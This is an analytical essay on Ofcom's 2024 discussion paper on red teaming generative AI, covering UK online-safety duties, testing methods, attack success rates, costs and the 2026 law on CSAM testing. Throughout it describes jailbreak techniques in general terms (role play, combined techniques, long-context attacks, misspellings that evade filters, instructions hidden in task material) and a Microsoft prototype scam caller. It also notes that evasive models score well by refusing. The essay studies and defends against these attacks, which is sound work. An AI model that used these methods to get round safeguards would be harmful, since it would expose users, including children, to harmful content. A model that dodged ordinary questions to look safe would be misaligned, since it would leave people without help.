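# Ofcom's 2024 discussion paper "Red Teaming for GenAI Harms"

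## What is Ofcom's red-teaming paper, and how does it define the method?

Ofcom is the UK's regulator for communications and, since 2023, for online safety. On 23 July 2024 it published a discussion paper called *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*. In the paper, red teaming means attacking a generative AI (GenAI) model with prompts to see whether it will produce harmful content. GenAI models produce text, images, audio or video. By 2024 social media sites, search engines, dating apps and gaming platforms had all started building them into their services. Criminals were using them too, and the paper mentions child sexual abuse material, cheap deepfake adverts and synthetic terrorist content.

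Every major model developer already claimed to do some kind of red teaming, but Ofcom found no agreement on how to do it, what skills it requires, or what outcomes it should produce. This left firms unsure whether to try it and Ofcom unsure whether to recommend it to the services it regulates. The paper is mostly an attempt to get closer to an answer.

### The duties behind it

Ofcom's interest comes from the UK's *Online Safety Act* (2023), which regulates two main kinds of service. On a user-to-user service, such as a social media site, people can encounter content that other users generate, upload or share. A search service is, or includes, a search engine. The Act applies to services with links to the UK unless they are exempt. Having a significant number of UK users is enough to count as a link.

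Providers must first assess the risk from illegal content (section 9 for user-to-user services, section 26 for search services) and from content that is harmful to children (sections 11 and 28). They must then reduce those risks, under sections 10 and 27 for illegal content and sections 12 and 29 for children. The measures they take must be proportionate, which depends partly on the assessment's findings and partly on the provider's size and capacity.

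Under sections 9 and 11, a provider must do a further assessment before it makes any significant change to the design or operation of its service. Adding a chatbot could easily be such a change. Parliament listed what the assessment has to cover, including the user base and the service's riskier functions, but it didn't prescribe a testing method. Red teaming is one possible method.

Ofcom usually tells services what to do through Codes of Practice, which set out recommended measures. It has to consult on each Code, and the draft goes before Parliament. Under section 49 of the Online Safety Act, a provider that adopts the recommended measures counts as complying with the related duty. Providers can choose other measures, as Ofcom tells them in its web guide *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*, but then they lose that automatic protection.

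### Status and evidence

The red-teaming paper is a discussion paper, not a Code. Ofcom states in the paper that it "is not formal guidance", that it doesn't recommend or require specific actions, and that discussion papers don't necessarily represent Ofcom's concluded position. This wording is standard, and Ofcom put nearly the same note under *Deepfakes demean defraud disinform* (2024), its announcement of a companion paper on deepfakes published the same day.

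Digital Policy Alert wrongly describes the paper as guidance in *Issued Office of Communications guidance on Red Teaming for GenerativeAI Harms*, an entry in its tracker of technology rules. The law firm Wiggin, in *Red Teaming for GenAI harms*, correctly calls it a discussion paper but adds "and recommendations" in the headline. That wording is easier to excuse, since Ofcom sets out ten good practices and encourages firms to follow them. But Ofcom offers them as ways to improve exercises that firms "already conduct", and a firm that followed all ten would not get the protection that a Code gives.

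Ofcom interviewed experts, talked to firms with experience of red teaming, reviewed industry and academic literature, and sent staff to take part in real exercises. It doesn't say how many interviews it held or which exercises staff joined. It tends to introduce interview findings with phrases like "we heard that" or "one model developer told us", so when it reports that many developers test only once, before release, readers can't tell how many conversations this is based on. This seems fine for a paper meant to start a debate, but it would be weak support for a measure in a Code. Ofcom itself says it needs to learn more about costs and about effects on privacy and free expression.

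### What counts as red teaming

Ofcom describes red teaming as a way of evaluating a GenAI model by looking for "vulnerabilities", meaning ways a prompt can get the model to generate harmful content. An evaluation is any assessment of a model against some metric. Many evaluations measure accuracy, such as how often a model answers health questions correctly, whereas red teaming measures safety.

This is narrower than it may sound. A chatbot that gives a child instructions for self-harm clearly has a vulnerability in this sense. A chatbot that leaks a user's emails has a problem that any security team would care about, but harmful content isn't the problem. (Ofcom isn't fully consistent here, because it later suggests that cloud companies could red team for "system wide security vulnerabilities".)

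Under the rest of the definition, testers write prompts for the particular model they are testing, so the prompts differ from one exercise to the next. They also adjust their testing as results come in, focusing more on a type of harm if early prompts suggest that the model is weak on it.

Ofcom gives the example of a social media platform installing a chatbot that generates audio-visual content and that children are likely to use. The platform is worried about pornography, so before writing any prompts, it looks at past incidents with similar chatbots and asks civil society groups how children tend to come across such material, including how they get from non-sexual to sexual content. It uses the answers to shape the prompts. If the team then discovers that misspelled words get past the content filter, the platform can update its list of prohibited prompts.

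Ofcom cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a sign of how much interest there was in red teaming, but the order used the term more broadly. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The system doesn't have to be generative, and flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *AI hacking in the White House's executive order*, pointed out that this definition goes beyond the usual meaning in security and doesn't necessarily require adversarial attacks.

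The difference probably reflects what each government wanted to control. The Online Safety Act largely covers what people encounter online, so Ofcom focuses on what a model will show them. The US order also covered weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control, and a test limited to harmful content would miss much of that.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled many Biden-era orders. In June 2026 he signed a new order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) stresses that this is voluntary.

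Ofcom is not fully consistent about whether red teaming includes fixing the vulnerabilities it finds. In the overview, Ofcom writes that the red team can work to "fix" them by adding safeguards. In a later chapter, it writes that red teaming "is not in and of itself a mitigation" and only identifies harms, which the organisation should then respond to. On this description, a firm's statement that it has red teamed its chatbot doesn't show whether the chatbot became safer. The later description is the better one. It matches practice at Microsoft, whose large red team looks for risks while separate product teams develop the mitigations. It also fits the Act, where assessing a risk and reducing it are separate duties.

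### Red teaming against the alternatives

Ofcom describes four other ways to evaluate a model, including A/B testing, user reporting and spot checks. In A/B testing, people compare answers from two models and pick the one that better fits a criterion, such as the firm's content policy. The AI developer Anthropic has used crowdworkers to rate its models for helpfulness and harmlessness this way. A/B testing shows which version is better, though both could be bad. User reporting lets people flag harmful content after release, so it captures real use, but somebody has to see the harm first. In spot checks, a firm regularly reviews a random sample of live responses for problems. Ofcom considers this one of the simplest methods and the least rigorous. A random sample will usually miss a rare failure that a red team would look for.

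Benchmark tests are the closest alternative to red teaming. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of prompts, so observers can compare models, which is hard to do with red-team results. Software typically runs the test and grades the answers.

Ofcom's main example is a benchmark called AI Safety from MLCommons, a consortium of industry and academic researchers. Ofcom overstates the benchmark's coverage by saying it has more than 43,000 prompts relating to 13 categories of harm, among them hate, violent crimes and suicide. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, defined 13 categories but wrote tests for only seven, with 43,090 prompts in total. They also warned against using this early version to assess the safety of real systems.

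The example still supports Ofcom's broader case for tailoring. Vidgen and colleagues designed the test only for an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, so the platform with the children's audio-visual chatbot would learn very little from the score.

Ofcom claims two big advantages for red teaming, one of which is flexibility. A single person can look at a few harms or a large team can cover many, and technical tools aren't strictly necessary. Ofcom concludes that most firms, even small ones, should be able to run a useful version they can afford.

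It is plausible that a small firm could red team within its budget, but Ofcom doesn't give enough support for the claim that this would be useful. If one employee spends an afternoon attacking a chatbot and finds nothing, the chatbot may be safe, or the employee may not have tried the right prompts. Ofcom's only worked example involves a large service, and Ofcom ends the paper by asking to what extent smaller services use red teaming. A small firm might also find a benchmark cheaper, since MLCommons released both the prompts for its benchmark and the software for running them.

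The other advantage is adaptability. When fraudsters invent a new scam or self-harm communities change their code words, red teamers can write new prompts straight away. Ofcom says benchmarks are "more difficult to modify".

That is partly right. Vidgen and colleagues planned frequent, numbered updates from the start. MLCommons has since replaced the early version with a family of benchmarks called AILuminate, which covers 12 hazard categories with over 24,000 prompts per language and includes a separate test for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Benchmarks do change, but their makers can't change the prompts for one firm and still compare that firm's model with everyone else's.

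A more serious weakness of fixed prompts is that a model can score well on them while keeping its flaws. Vidgen and colleagues worried that this would happen if published prompts ended up in training data or developers deliberately optimised for them. MLCommons now holds back half of its prompts for the official test. Red teamers who write fresh prompts mostly avoid the problem.

Ordinary benchmark scores can also make a model look safer than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings on the AILuminate benchmark in normal use, but every model tested did worse under adversarial prompts. This is a good reason to test models with adversarial prompts, although a jailbreak benchmark can do this without a red team.

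The best later evidence on how red teaming differs from benchmarking comes from *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, January 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team. One of its eight lessons is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking, because benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined. When a model gains a new ability, there may be no dataset for the harm it makes possible, so the red team has to work out what that harm would look like.

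In one operation, the Microsoft team wanted to know whether a more persuasive model could run scams. They wrote a prompt that got the model to accept the task and gave it persuasion techniques, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech tools. This produced a working prototype of an automated phone-style scammer, a risk that a fixed list of text prompts would not have revealed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't think red teaming should replace benchmarks, since it takes much more human effort. They suggest using what it finds to build new benchmarks. Their report is a company's account of its own work, and it doesn't measure how many problems red teaming caught that benchmarks had missed. But it supports Ofcom's point about tailoring, and it makes Ofcom's claim that red teaming suits firms with few resources look somewhat optimistic.

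### Who does the testing, and why deployers should repeat it

Ofcom describes four groups that can red team:

- **Model developers** build the models. They include Google, OpenAI and Meta, and they want to show customers that their products are safe. Some test once before release and others keep testing throughout development and deployment.
- **Application developers**, or deployers, put a model into a product. Snap did this with its My AI chatbot, and Roblox with a feature that lets users create gaming environments. Some firms, such as Meta, both build and deploy.
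- **Third parties** include governments, regulators, safety technology companies and civil society groups. They can bring expertise that a firm lacks, on terrorism for example. Some work for the firm and others act on their own initiative, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did when it tested six popular chatbots.
- **Infrastructure providers and model hosts** supply computing power or access to models. Hosts such as Hugging Face can limit access to a model that they consider high risk.

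Ofcom sees reason for a deployer to red team a model even if the developer has already done so, because the deployer knows things the developer doesn't, mainly who its users are and which harms tend to occur on its platform. The developer has to guess how a great many clients will use the model. It also may not share its full results, in which case the deployer can't know what the developer's tests missed.

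Bullwinkel and colleagues, drawing on Microsoft's experience, add a technical reason for testing the finished product. The same model can have quite different weaknesses in two applications, because each has its own filters, databases and connections to other software. They warn that an attack that works on the bare model may fail against the finished product, and that testers who look only at the model will miss holes elsewhere in the system. The stakes also differ when, in their example, the same model helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another.

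The legal duties to assess and reduce risk fall on whoever provides the regulated service. A social media company that buys a model can ask the developer for its test results, but it still has to assess the risk to its own users.

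## How does Ofcom say a red-team exercise should be run?

Ofcom splits an exercise into four stages: planning, running the attacks, analysing the results and acting on them. It lists its ten good practices at the end of the paper, but most belong to one of these stages.

### Planning

Ofcom suggests that the firm start by putting together a team of generalists (such as software testers and security hackers), experts in the harm (such as child safety specialists, doctors and lawyers) and engineers who can automate parts of the work. Practice 3 is to make the team diverse in skills and social background, because this limits blind spots.

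The paper's best example of this comes from ActiveFence, a safety technology company that tested several language models with researchers who specialised in child safety, suicide, self-harm, hate speech and misinformation. The researchers produced over 20,000 prompts in seven languages, with native speakers writing or translating them. For Bengali hate speech, they used the phrasing of Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists who are hostile to Hindus, which a team of English speakers would probably not have known.

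Practice 1 is to define the harm clearly and give examples of what counts. Snap did this well when it tested its first text-to-image product before launch. It worked with HackerOne, a company that connects firms with vetted hackers, to run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each flaw they find. Snap began with eight categories of harmful imagery, including violence and eating disorders, and turned them into more than 100 descriptions of specific images. Researchers then tried to get the model to produce those images, and Snap paid for the most realistic version of each. Once someone succeeded, Snap removed that description from the list.

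A second round had ten descriptions, which were harder and paid more, and only four of the 21 researchers got anything. HackerOne sells this service, so its account isn't neutral, but the method makes sense because people can agree more easily on whether an image shows a listed scene than on whether it is "harmful".

The team also has to choose its objectives. In a targeted exercise, it looks for particular harms, which it might choose from the firm's risk assessment, user complaints or the law. A service could test for what the Online Safety Act calls "primary priority content", which covers pornography and content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. In an open-ended exercise, the team looks for any harmful content, including kinds that nobody expected.

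Ofcom says its practices should hold in all circumstances, but practice 1, defining the harm, is hard to apply to an open-ended exercise. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose their own topics and tried to make a chatbot behave badly. The researchers deliberately let the workers judge what counted as "harmful". The results included obvious problems and subtle ones, such as unethical outputs that weren't violent. A strict definition at the start might have steered workers away from the subtle ones. For open-ended work, it seems better to define the harm when grading the results.

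Practice 5 is to match resources to risk. A model with more features and more users needs a bigger exercise, and a team that handles very sensitive content needs support. The scope also depends on who uses the model and how they access it, since a firm has more control over its own chatbot than over an open model that anyone can download.

Next, the team writes scenarios and personas that imitate likely users. Ofcom describes three common types of scenario:

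- **Ordinary use:** testers enter innocent prompts to see whether harmful content comes back anyway. Ofcom mentions Google's AI Overviews, a search feature that generated the advice that eating rocks can be healthy.
- **Deliberate misuse:** testers imitate fraudsters, terrorist groups or hostile states that want harmful content.
- **Bypassing filters:** testers vary the wording of a prompt to see whether a safety filter still catches it.

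The last two overlap a lot, since a fraudster who runs into a filter will try to get around it. A security-minded team is most likely to neglect ordinary use, which matters most for children who come across harmful content by accident.

### Running the attacks

Testers can write the prompts, enter them and review the answers themselves, or use software for some or all of this. Ofcom sees human testers' main strength as their freedom to change course partway through. Automation's main strength is scale, because a language model can turn a few prompts into thousands. Ofcom also cites research by Perez and colleagues that found model-written prompts compare well with human-written ones in diversity and complexity.

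Teams can choose from several kinds of attack, such as asking the model to play a character. Ofcom warns that a model that resists each technique on its own often fails when techniques are combined. People also keep discovering new techniques. Anthropic, for example, found one that became possible only because newer models can take in much longer prompts. Ofcom therefore recommends, as practice 10, that teams keep up with research and share experience with other testers.

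Some of Ofcom's contrast between people and software is now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company has trained a model to do red teaming. The model sends a prompt, looks at the response and tries again, which is the kind of adjustment Ofcom credited to people. The Technology Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, argues in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that manual testers can still find new routes and subtle failures that automated tests may miss. But OpenAI reports that an early version of its model found a new class of attack, so people's advantage is at least smaller than it was.

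### Analysing the results

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR):

**ASR = harmful outputs ÷ attack prompts**

Ofcom suggests breaking down the attack success rate (ASR) by technique and by type of content, because this shows the firm where the model is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team enters 2,000 prompts and 60 of them produce the harm in question. The overall ASR is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%. If 200 of the prompts used role play and produced 40 of the 60 harmful outputs, the ASR is 20% for role play and about 1% for everything else.

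Practice 2 is to set metrics like this one, along with safety thresholds. A threshold is the level above which the firm treats the model as unsafe for a given harm or type of attack. Ofcom doesn't give a threshold for any harm or explain how to pick one.

This is a serious gap, because an overall ASR depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If the invented team had written 1,000 role-play prompts and 1,000 others, the same model would have scored about 11%. With a 5% threshold, it would pass with the original mix and fail with this one. A threshold for the overall score means little unless the firm also fixes the mix of prompts in advance. Fixing the mix removes some of the flexibility that Ofcom likes about red teaming.

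A count of harmful outputs is misleading without the number of attempts. The Technology Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a very different result from 500 in 10 million. It adds that a rising count may only show that the testers have improved. The argument is right, although technology companies have an obvious interest in not being ranked by their failures.

The ASR can also understate what a persistent user can do. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, somebody who tries 15 times has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Some developers now report success rates over repeated attempts. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security company Gray Swan estimated a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, against 27.0% for an earlier model. These attacks hid instructions in material the model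 reads while doing a task, so the harms were ones such as data theft. The same measure would also suit a children's chatbot, since a teenager can easily try 15 times.

A model can also get a low ASR by being useless. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, the hardest models to attack generated 16 answers and kept the least harmful, and they tended to be harmless because they were evasive. A chatbot that won't discuss food would do very well on an eating-disorder test, but it wouldn't help a child who asked for help. None of the ten practices includes measuring evasiveness.

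Grading responses on a finer scale than "safe" or "unsafe" helps a little. ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates clear refusals from irrelevant responses and from responses where the model didn't recognise the prompt. It argues that the last two are still warnings, because a more capable version of the model might understand the prompt and comply.

### Acting on the results

Practice 7 is to be ready to act on the results, with time and money set aside. A firm can retrain the model on different data, block the prompts that caused problems, filter the outputs or change its future tests. Experts told Ofcom that firms find this difficult and sometimes skip it because they are eager to release the model.

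One expert also said that a firm is less likely to fix a flaw that appears only after a very long exchange, say more than 20 interactions, because ordinary users rarely go that far. That looks like a poor reason not to fix a flaw in 2026. OpenAI now simulates long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, because some failures may emerge only in long conversations.

Practice 8 is to keep open the option of cancelling the release, or limiting it to a few trusted users, in case no safeguard is enough. OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine, which generates synthetic speech, after small tests showed a high risk of misuse.

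Practice 6 is to document the methods and share the results as widely as possible, including with end users. This would help a deployer find out what the developer has already tested. Ofcom doesn't discuss the risk that detailed results will also help attackers. A firm could reasonably publish its methods and success rates while withholding the attack prompts that still work.

Practice 4 is to repeat the exercise after every major change, ideally before and after adding safeguards and again once the model is in use. Some outside testing already works like this. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, red-teams OpenAI's biological safeguards, and OpenAI describes this work as ongoing and not tied to a single launch.

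Practice 9 is not to rely on red teaming alone, and Ganguli and colleagues provide good evidence for it. In earlier tests with fixed questions, instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless had seemed to make it safer, but when people attacked the models freely, those with the instructions weren't significantly harder to break than those without. A firm that used only one of these methods would have missed the difference in results.

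### Ofcom's fictional case

Ofcom uses an invented example to show how the stages work together. A large social media service, used mainly by children, is considering adding a chatbot that generates text and images. It wants to know whether the chatbot will produce eating-disorder content.

The service forms a team from its own staff and brings in an outside expert on child safety and eating disorders. The team agrees on a definition of the harmful content, using Ofcom's draft guidance for examples of what does and doesn't count. It reviews past incidents on the service and asks the model's developer about known weaknesses. Then it invents personas. One is a child who comes across the content by accident while looking at posts about exercise, food or celebrities. Another already has an eating disorder and goes looking for it.

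The team writes the first prompts by hand, and a language model generates variations until there are 10,000. Classifiers, which are programs that label content automatically, then identify the harmful outputs. The chatbot is weaker on images than on text, and especially weak against role play. The service adds filters for both problems, delays the launch until they are in place, and sends a report to the developer and to groups that support people with eating disorders.

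The exercise is sensible, but the fictional service doesn't follow all of Ofcom's advice. It never sets a safety threshold, so it isn't clear what result would have stopped the launch. Practice 4 recommends repeating the test after adding the filters, but the service doesn't do this, so as written, it launches with untested filters.

Ofcom estimates the staff time for a service that is doing this for the first time:

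| Phase | People | Days each | Person-days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assemble the team | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Set objectives and scope | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Develop scenarios | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Run the exercise | 11 | 5 | 55 |
| Analyse the results | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Draft the report | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | **12 different people** | **38 if phases run in sequence** | **143** |

The 12 people are an AI specialist, a specialist in the harm and ten technologists. If the phases ran one after another, the exercise would take 38 working days, or just under eight weeks. The total of 98 in Ofcom's table is the sum of its column for days per person, not the length of the project. Ofcom lists each role separately in each phase, so two specialists who spend the same five days assembling the team add ten to the total, while the ten technologists who run the attacks share one row and add only five.

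The workload is very uneven. The AI specialist works all 38 days, while nine of the technologists work only five. The harm specialist has no time allotted for the week when the attacks run. This is odd, because Ofcom values being able to change direction during testing, and the harm specialist is the most likely to notice something the others have missed.

Ofcom leaves out computing costs, which it expects to be small for most services because they can reuse existing equipment. It estimates that this exercise needs at least four A100s, a type of high-end AI chip. A small company without spare capacity could pay more, and costs can rise tenfold or more if a model needs several computers to run. Ofcom also leaves out the cost of any safeguards, since that depends on what the team finds. This is fair for an estimate of testing alone, but a firm that means to follow practice 7 has to budget for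 safeguards too. The table also omits lawyers and programme managers, which Ofcom mentions elsewhere as possible costs.

Ofcom doesn't estimate what the 143 person-days would cost. At $100 an hour, roughly what OpenAI reportedly paid outside experts to test GPT-4, 143 eight-hour days would cost about $114,000. This is a rough estimate because wages vary widely. A large platform could afford that without much trouble, but a small one might not.

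### What developers spent, and how they test now

At the end of the paper, Ofcom asks whether its estimate is comparable to real exercises. It had little to compare it with, because no firm published its full costs. The staffing figures that it did find are from 2022 and 2023:

- Meta used 350 people to test its Llama 2 model, including outside experts, contractors and about 20 employees.
- OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4, and each spent 10 to 40 hours on it over six months.
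- Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour over eight months.

The OpenAI figures come to 500 to 2,000 hours, or about 63 to 250 eight-hour days. Ofcom's 143 days falls inside that range, though the range covers only the outside experts, not the staff who organised them. Meta's headcount is of little use for comparison without the hours worked.

Anthropic's exercise is easier to reconstruct. Ofcom describes it as nearly 40,000 prompts, but Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks, each a conversation that could include several prompts. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. At that pace, collecting all the attacks would take at most about 3,900 hours, or 490 eight-hour days. The headcount is also misleading because about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

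Large developers have since automated much more of this. OpenAI says that human red teaming takes too long to keep up with its models and can't produce enough varied attacks to train them on. It trained its attacker model with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge body of data. OpenAI also used attacker models to write the fixed set of jailbreak prompts it used on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so the company could check whether the model's defences worked against unfamiliar attacks.

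People are still involved in the process. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes internal and external jailbreak testing of the same model alongside the automated attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models reports that the company ran most evaluations itself and also used outside evaluators. Anthropic also still hires crowdworkers for adversarial testing, now through data-work platforms.

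Anthropic and OpenAI also test for disordered eating, the harm in Ofcom's fictional case. Eating disorders are one of OpenAI's six categories of tests for users under 18. OpenAI builds these tests from difficult real conversations, including adversarial ones.

Cheaper automated attacks would mainly reduce the 55 person-days that Ofcom allows for running the exercise at a service like the one in the fictional case. The other 88 are for finding the right people, agreeing on what counts as harmful, developing scenarios, analysing the results and writing the report. Software can help with some of this work, but the service still needs someone who understands eating disorders.

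## What limits does Ofcom admit, and which have changed since 2024?

Ofcom considers six limits inherent to red teaming: audio and video are hard to review, reviewers make mistakes, tests never fully match real use, results are hard to compare, some tests are illegal, and the work can distress the people who do it. It also names three barriers from outside the method. The biggest change since 2024 is a new law on testing for child sexual abuse material, though it doesn't yet seem to have made any test legal.

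### Reviewing what the model produces

Audio and video take longer to review than a text answer or an image, which gives the reviewer one thing to check. An audio file can run for several minutes, and a video has many frames as well as a soundtrack, so review costs more and reviewers miss more. Models that accept images or sound as input are even harder to test, because testers have to vary what they upload as well as what they write.

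The service in Ofcom's fictional case entered 10,000 prompts. If each had produced a one-minute video, watching them all once would take about 167 hours. One of Ofcom's interviewees said that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. At that rate, eight people would reach that point before all the videos had been watched.

Video also matters more than it did in 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse*, 2026).

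Classifiers can save firms time, but they sometimes flag harmless content and miss harmful content. One developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had flagged belly buttons as sexual content. They had also flagged adults holding alcoholic drinks, though they were meant to flag only children. Subtle harms are especially difficult, since a classifier can treat advice for a suicidal person as content that promotes suicide. In a separate Ofcom study of hate-speech classifiers, one popular tool misidentified 87% of the hate speech in a test dataset.

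A miss rate like that would make the attack success rate (ASR) almost meaningless. Suppose 10,000 prompts produce 500 hateful outputs, a true ASR of 5%. A tool that misses 87% of them finds only 65, so the firm reports 0.65% (ignoring false alarms). The 87% comes from one tool and one dataset, and other tools may do much better. But a firm can't tell how much its own tool misses unless people check a sample of the outputs it passed as safe. None of Ofcom's ten practices includes this check.

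Ofcom cites OpenAI research in which automated labelling was about as good as labelling by human moderators with minimal training. Experienced, well-trained moderators did better than both.

Using more people also exposes more people to the material. Anthropic has warned that even reading the attack prompts, without the model's answers, can cause offence and anxiety. It set up online spaces where its red teamers could ask questions and chat about things other than work. Snap and HackerOne blurred harmful images until a tester chose to reveal them. These measures are sensible, but they don't remove the trade-off, because a firm that spares its staff by automating the review relies more heavily on the classifier being right.

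### Matching real use and comparing results

People can use a GenAI model in endless ways, so no red team will find every vulnerability. One expert told Ofcom that red teams struggle to match real offenders, who may spend hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, one message at a time.

This limit has partly changed. With automated attackers and simulated long conversations like OpenAI's, a large developer can test far more persistently than it could in 2024, but persistence doesn't help it test for a use that nobody has thought of.

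The comparison problem is less about technology. Suppose Model A fails on 10% of role-play prompts and 1% of direct requests. Its overall ASR again depends on the mix:

- Even mix: (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 1%) = 5.5%
- 10% role play, 90% direct requests: (0.1 × 10%) + (0.9 × 1%) = 1.9%

Suppose Model B is safer than Model A on both counts, failing on 8% of role-play prompts and 0.8% of direct requests. If Model B's developer uses an even mix, its overall failure rate is 4.4%. If Model A's developer uses the 10/90 mix, Model A's rate is 1.9%, so the safer model's reported failure rate is more than twice as high.

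Publishing the rate for each type of prompt would solve the problem in this example, but not in every comparison, because one team's role-play prompts may be more cleverly written than another's.

Ofcom notes that even two exercises in the same organisation can be hard to compare. This complicates its advice to repeat the test after every major change. If the attack success rate falls from one round to the next, the model may be safer or the new prompts may be weaker. A firm can address this by running the old prompts alongside the new ones, in effect using them as a small private benchmark.

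### Testing for child sexual abuse material

In the UK it is a crime to make, possess, show or distribute CSAM, or to try to. A red team that gets a model to produce it therefore makes an illegal image, whatever the team's reasons. In 2024 Ofcom told firms to seek legal advice if they were unsure what they could legally do.

The paper also describes a workaround from Thorn, a child-safety technology organisation. Testers check separately whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. If it can do both, they infer that it could also produce CSAM.

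That inference is reasonable for a model's capabilities, but it reveals little about the safeguards. If a model can do both, the indirect test would give the same result whether its filter reliably blocked the combination or failed half the time. The Home Office recognised this problem in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, dated 12 November 2025, writing that developers couldn't identify when safeguards fail or check whether their fixes work.

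The government announced a solution the same day in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), which proposed a legal defence for authorised testers. The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a narrower power to authorise tests for child sexual abuse material. According to the minister, Lord Hanson, in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), the new version also covered extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children.

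The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence for "technology testing activities". These are activities connected with testing whether a technology could create prohibited material, or investigating whether somebody made or adapted it for that purpose. Section 112 lists the offences the defence can cover. None are terrorism offences, so the defence wouldn't protect a team whose tests produced illegal terrorist material.

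The Act doesn't specify what kinds of organisation can become testers. The government has mentioned AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and according to the Home Office memorandum, officials in government departments could also be authorised. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, impose fees to cover the government's costs, and make breaking a condition an offence punishable by a fine. The government also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and to protect the researchers' wellbeing.

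Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, giving ministers the power to make regulations. The defence itself won't exist until ministers write those regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them, and ministers don't appear to have written them by early December 2026. If they haven't, a developer that tests directly for CSAM still risks prosecution, as it did when Ofcom published its paper.

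The delay is partly understandable, because a badly run testing scheme could itself become a source of abuse images. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a transcript of a Lords debate, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards". The regulations also have to settle difficult details such as whether a tester may keep illegal outputs to train a better filter, which the Act's definition of testing leaves unclear.

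The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model made or adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence wasn't yet in force in August 2026. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers. Ofcom has its own defence when carrying out its online safety work. An outside researcher examining such a model would probably need the testing defence, unless the work counted as preventing or investigating crime.

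### Should testing be compulsory?

Child-protection groups welcomed the defence but objected that nobody has to use it. The day the government announced it, Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC said that testing "cannot be optional", as the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). The Internet Watch Foundation, which could itself become an authorised tester, wants companies to be required to test their systems before release. In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, it cites a March 2026 poll in which 78% of UK adults agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before releasing products.

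Baroness Kidron and three other peers proposed Amendment 209, in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers, which would have made providers of online services assess how likely people were to use their services to create child abuse images. Providers covered by the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days. One peer, in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*, said the amendment would also require firms to reduce the risk within 14 days and hold companies outside the Act to the same standard through the National Crime Agency.

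Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records two objections raised in the Lords. Lord Hanson had argued that the duty would place "unmanageable and unnecessary operational burdens" on the National Crime Agency and Ofcom, and would duplicate the Online Safety Act. Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, sympathised with the aim but asked what standard anyone would use to judge assessments that companies carried out themselves, and what would happen if an assessment was superficial.

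Lord Hanson's point about duplication is somewhat persuasive for a social media company with a chatbot, which already has to assess the risk of illegal content. It is much less persuasive for a company that only builds models and doesn't run a regulated service. Lord Davies's question is harder to answer. Without a standard for testing, a firm could enter 50 weak prompts, get no illegal images and report a low risk, and Ofcom would struggle to show that the firm had done anything wrong.

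Still, the charities are right about the incentives. A firm that applies to become an authorised tester may have to pay fees, could be fined for breaking a condition, and has to spend money fixing any serious problem it finds. It can avoid all of this by not applying, so the firms that most need to test are probably the least likely to volunteer.

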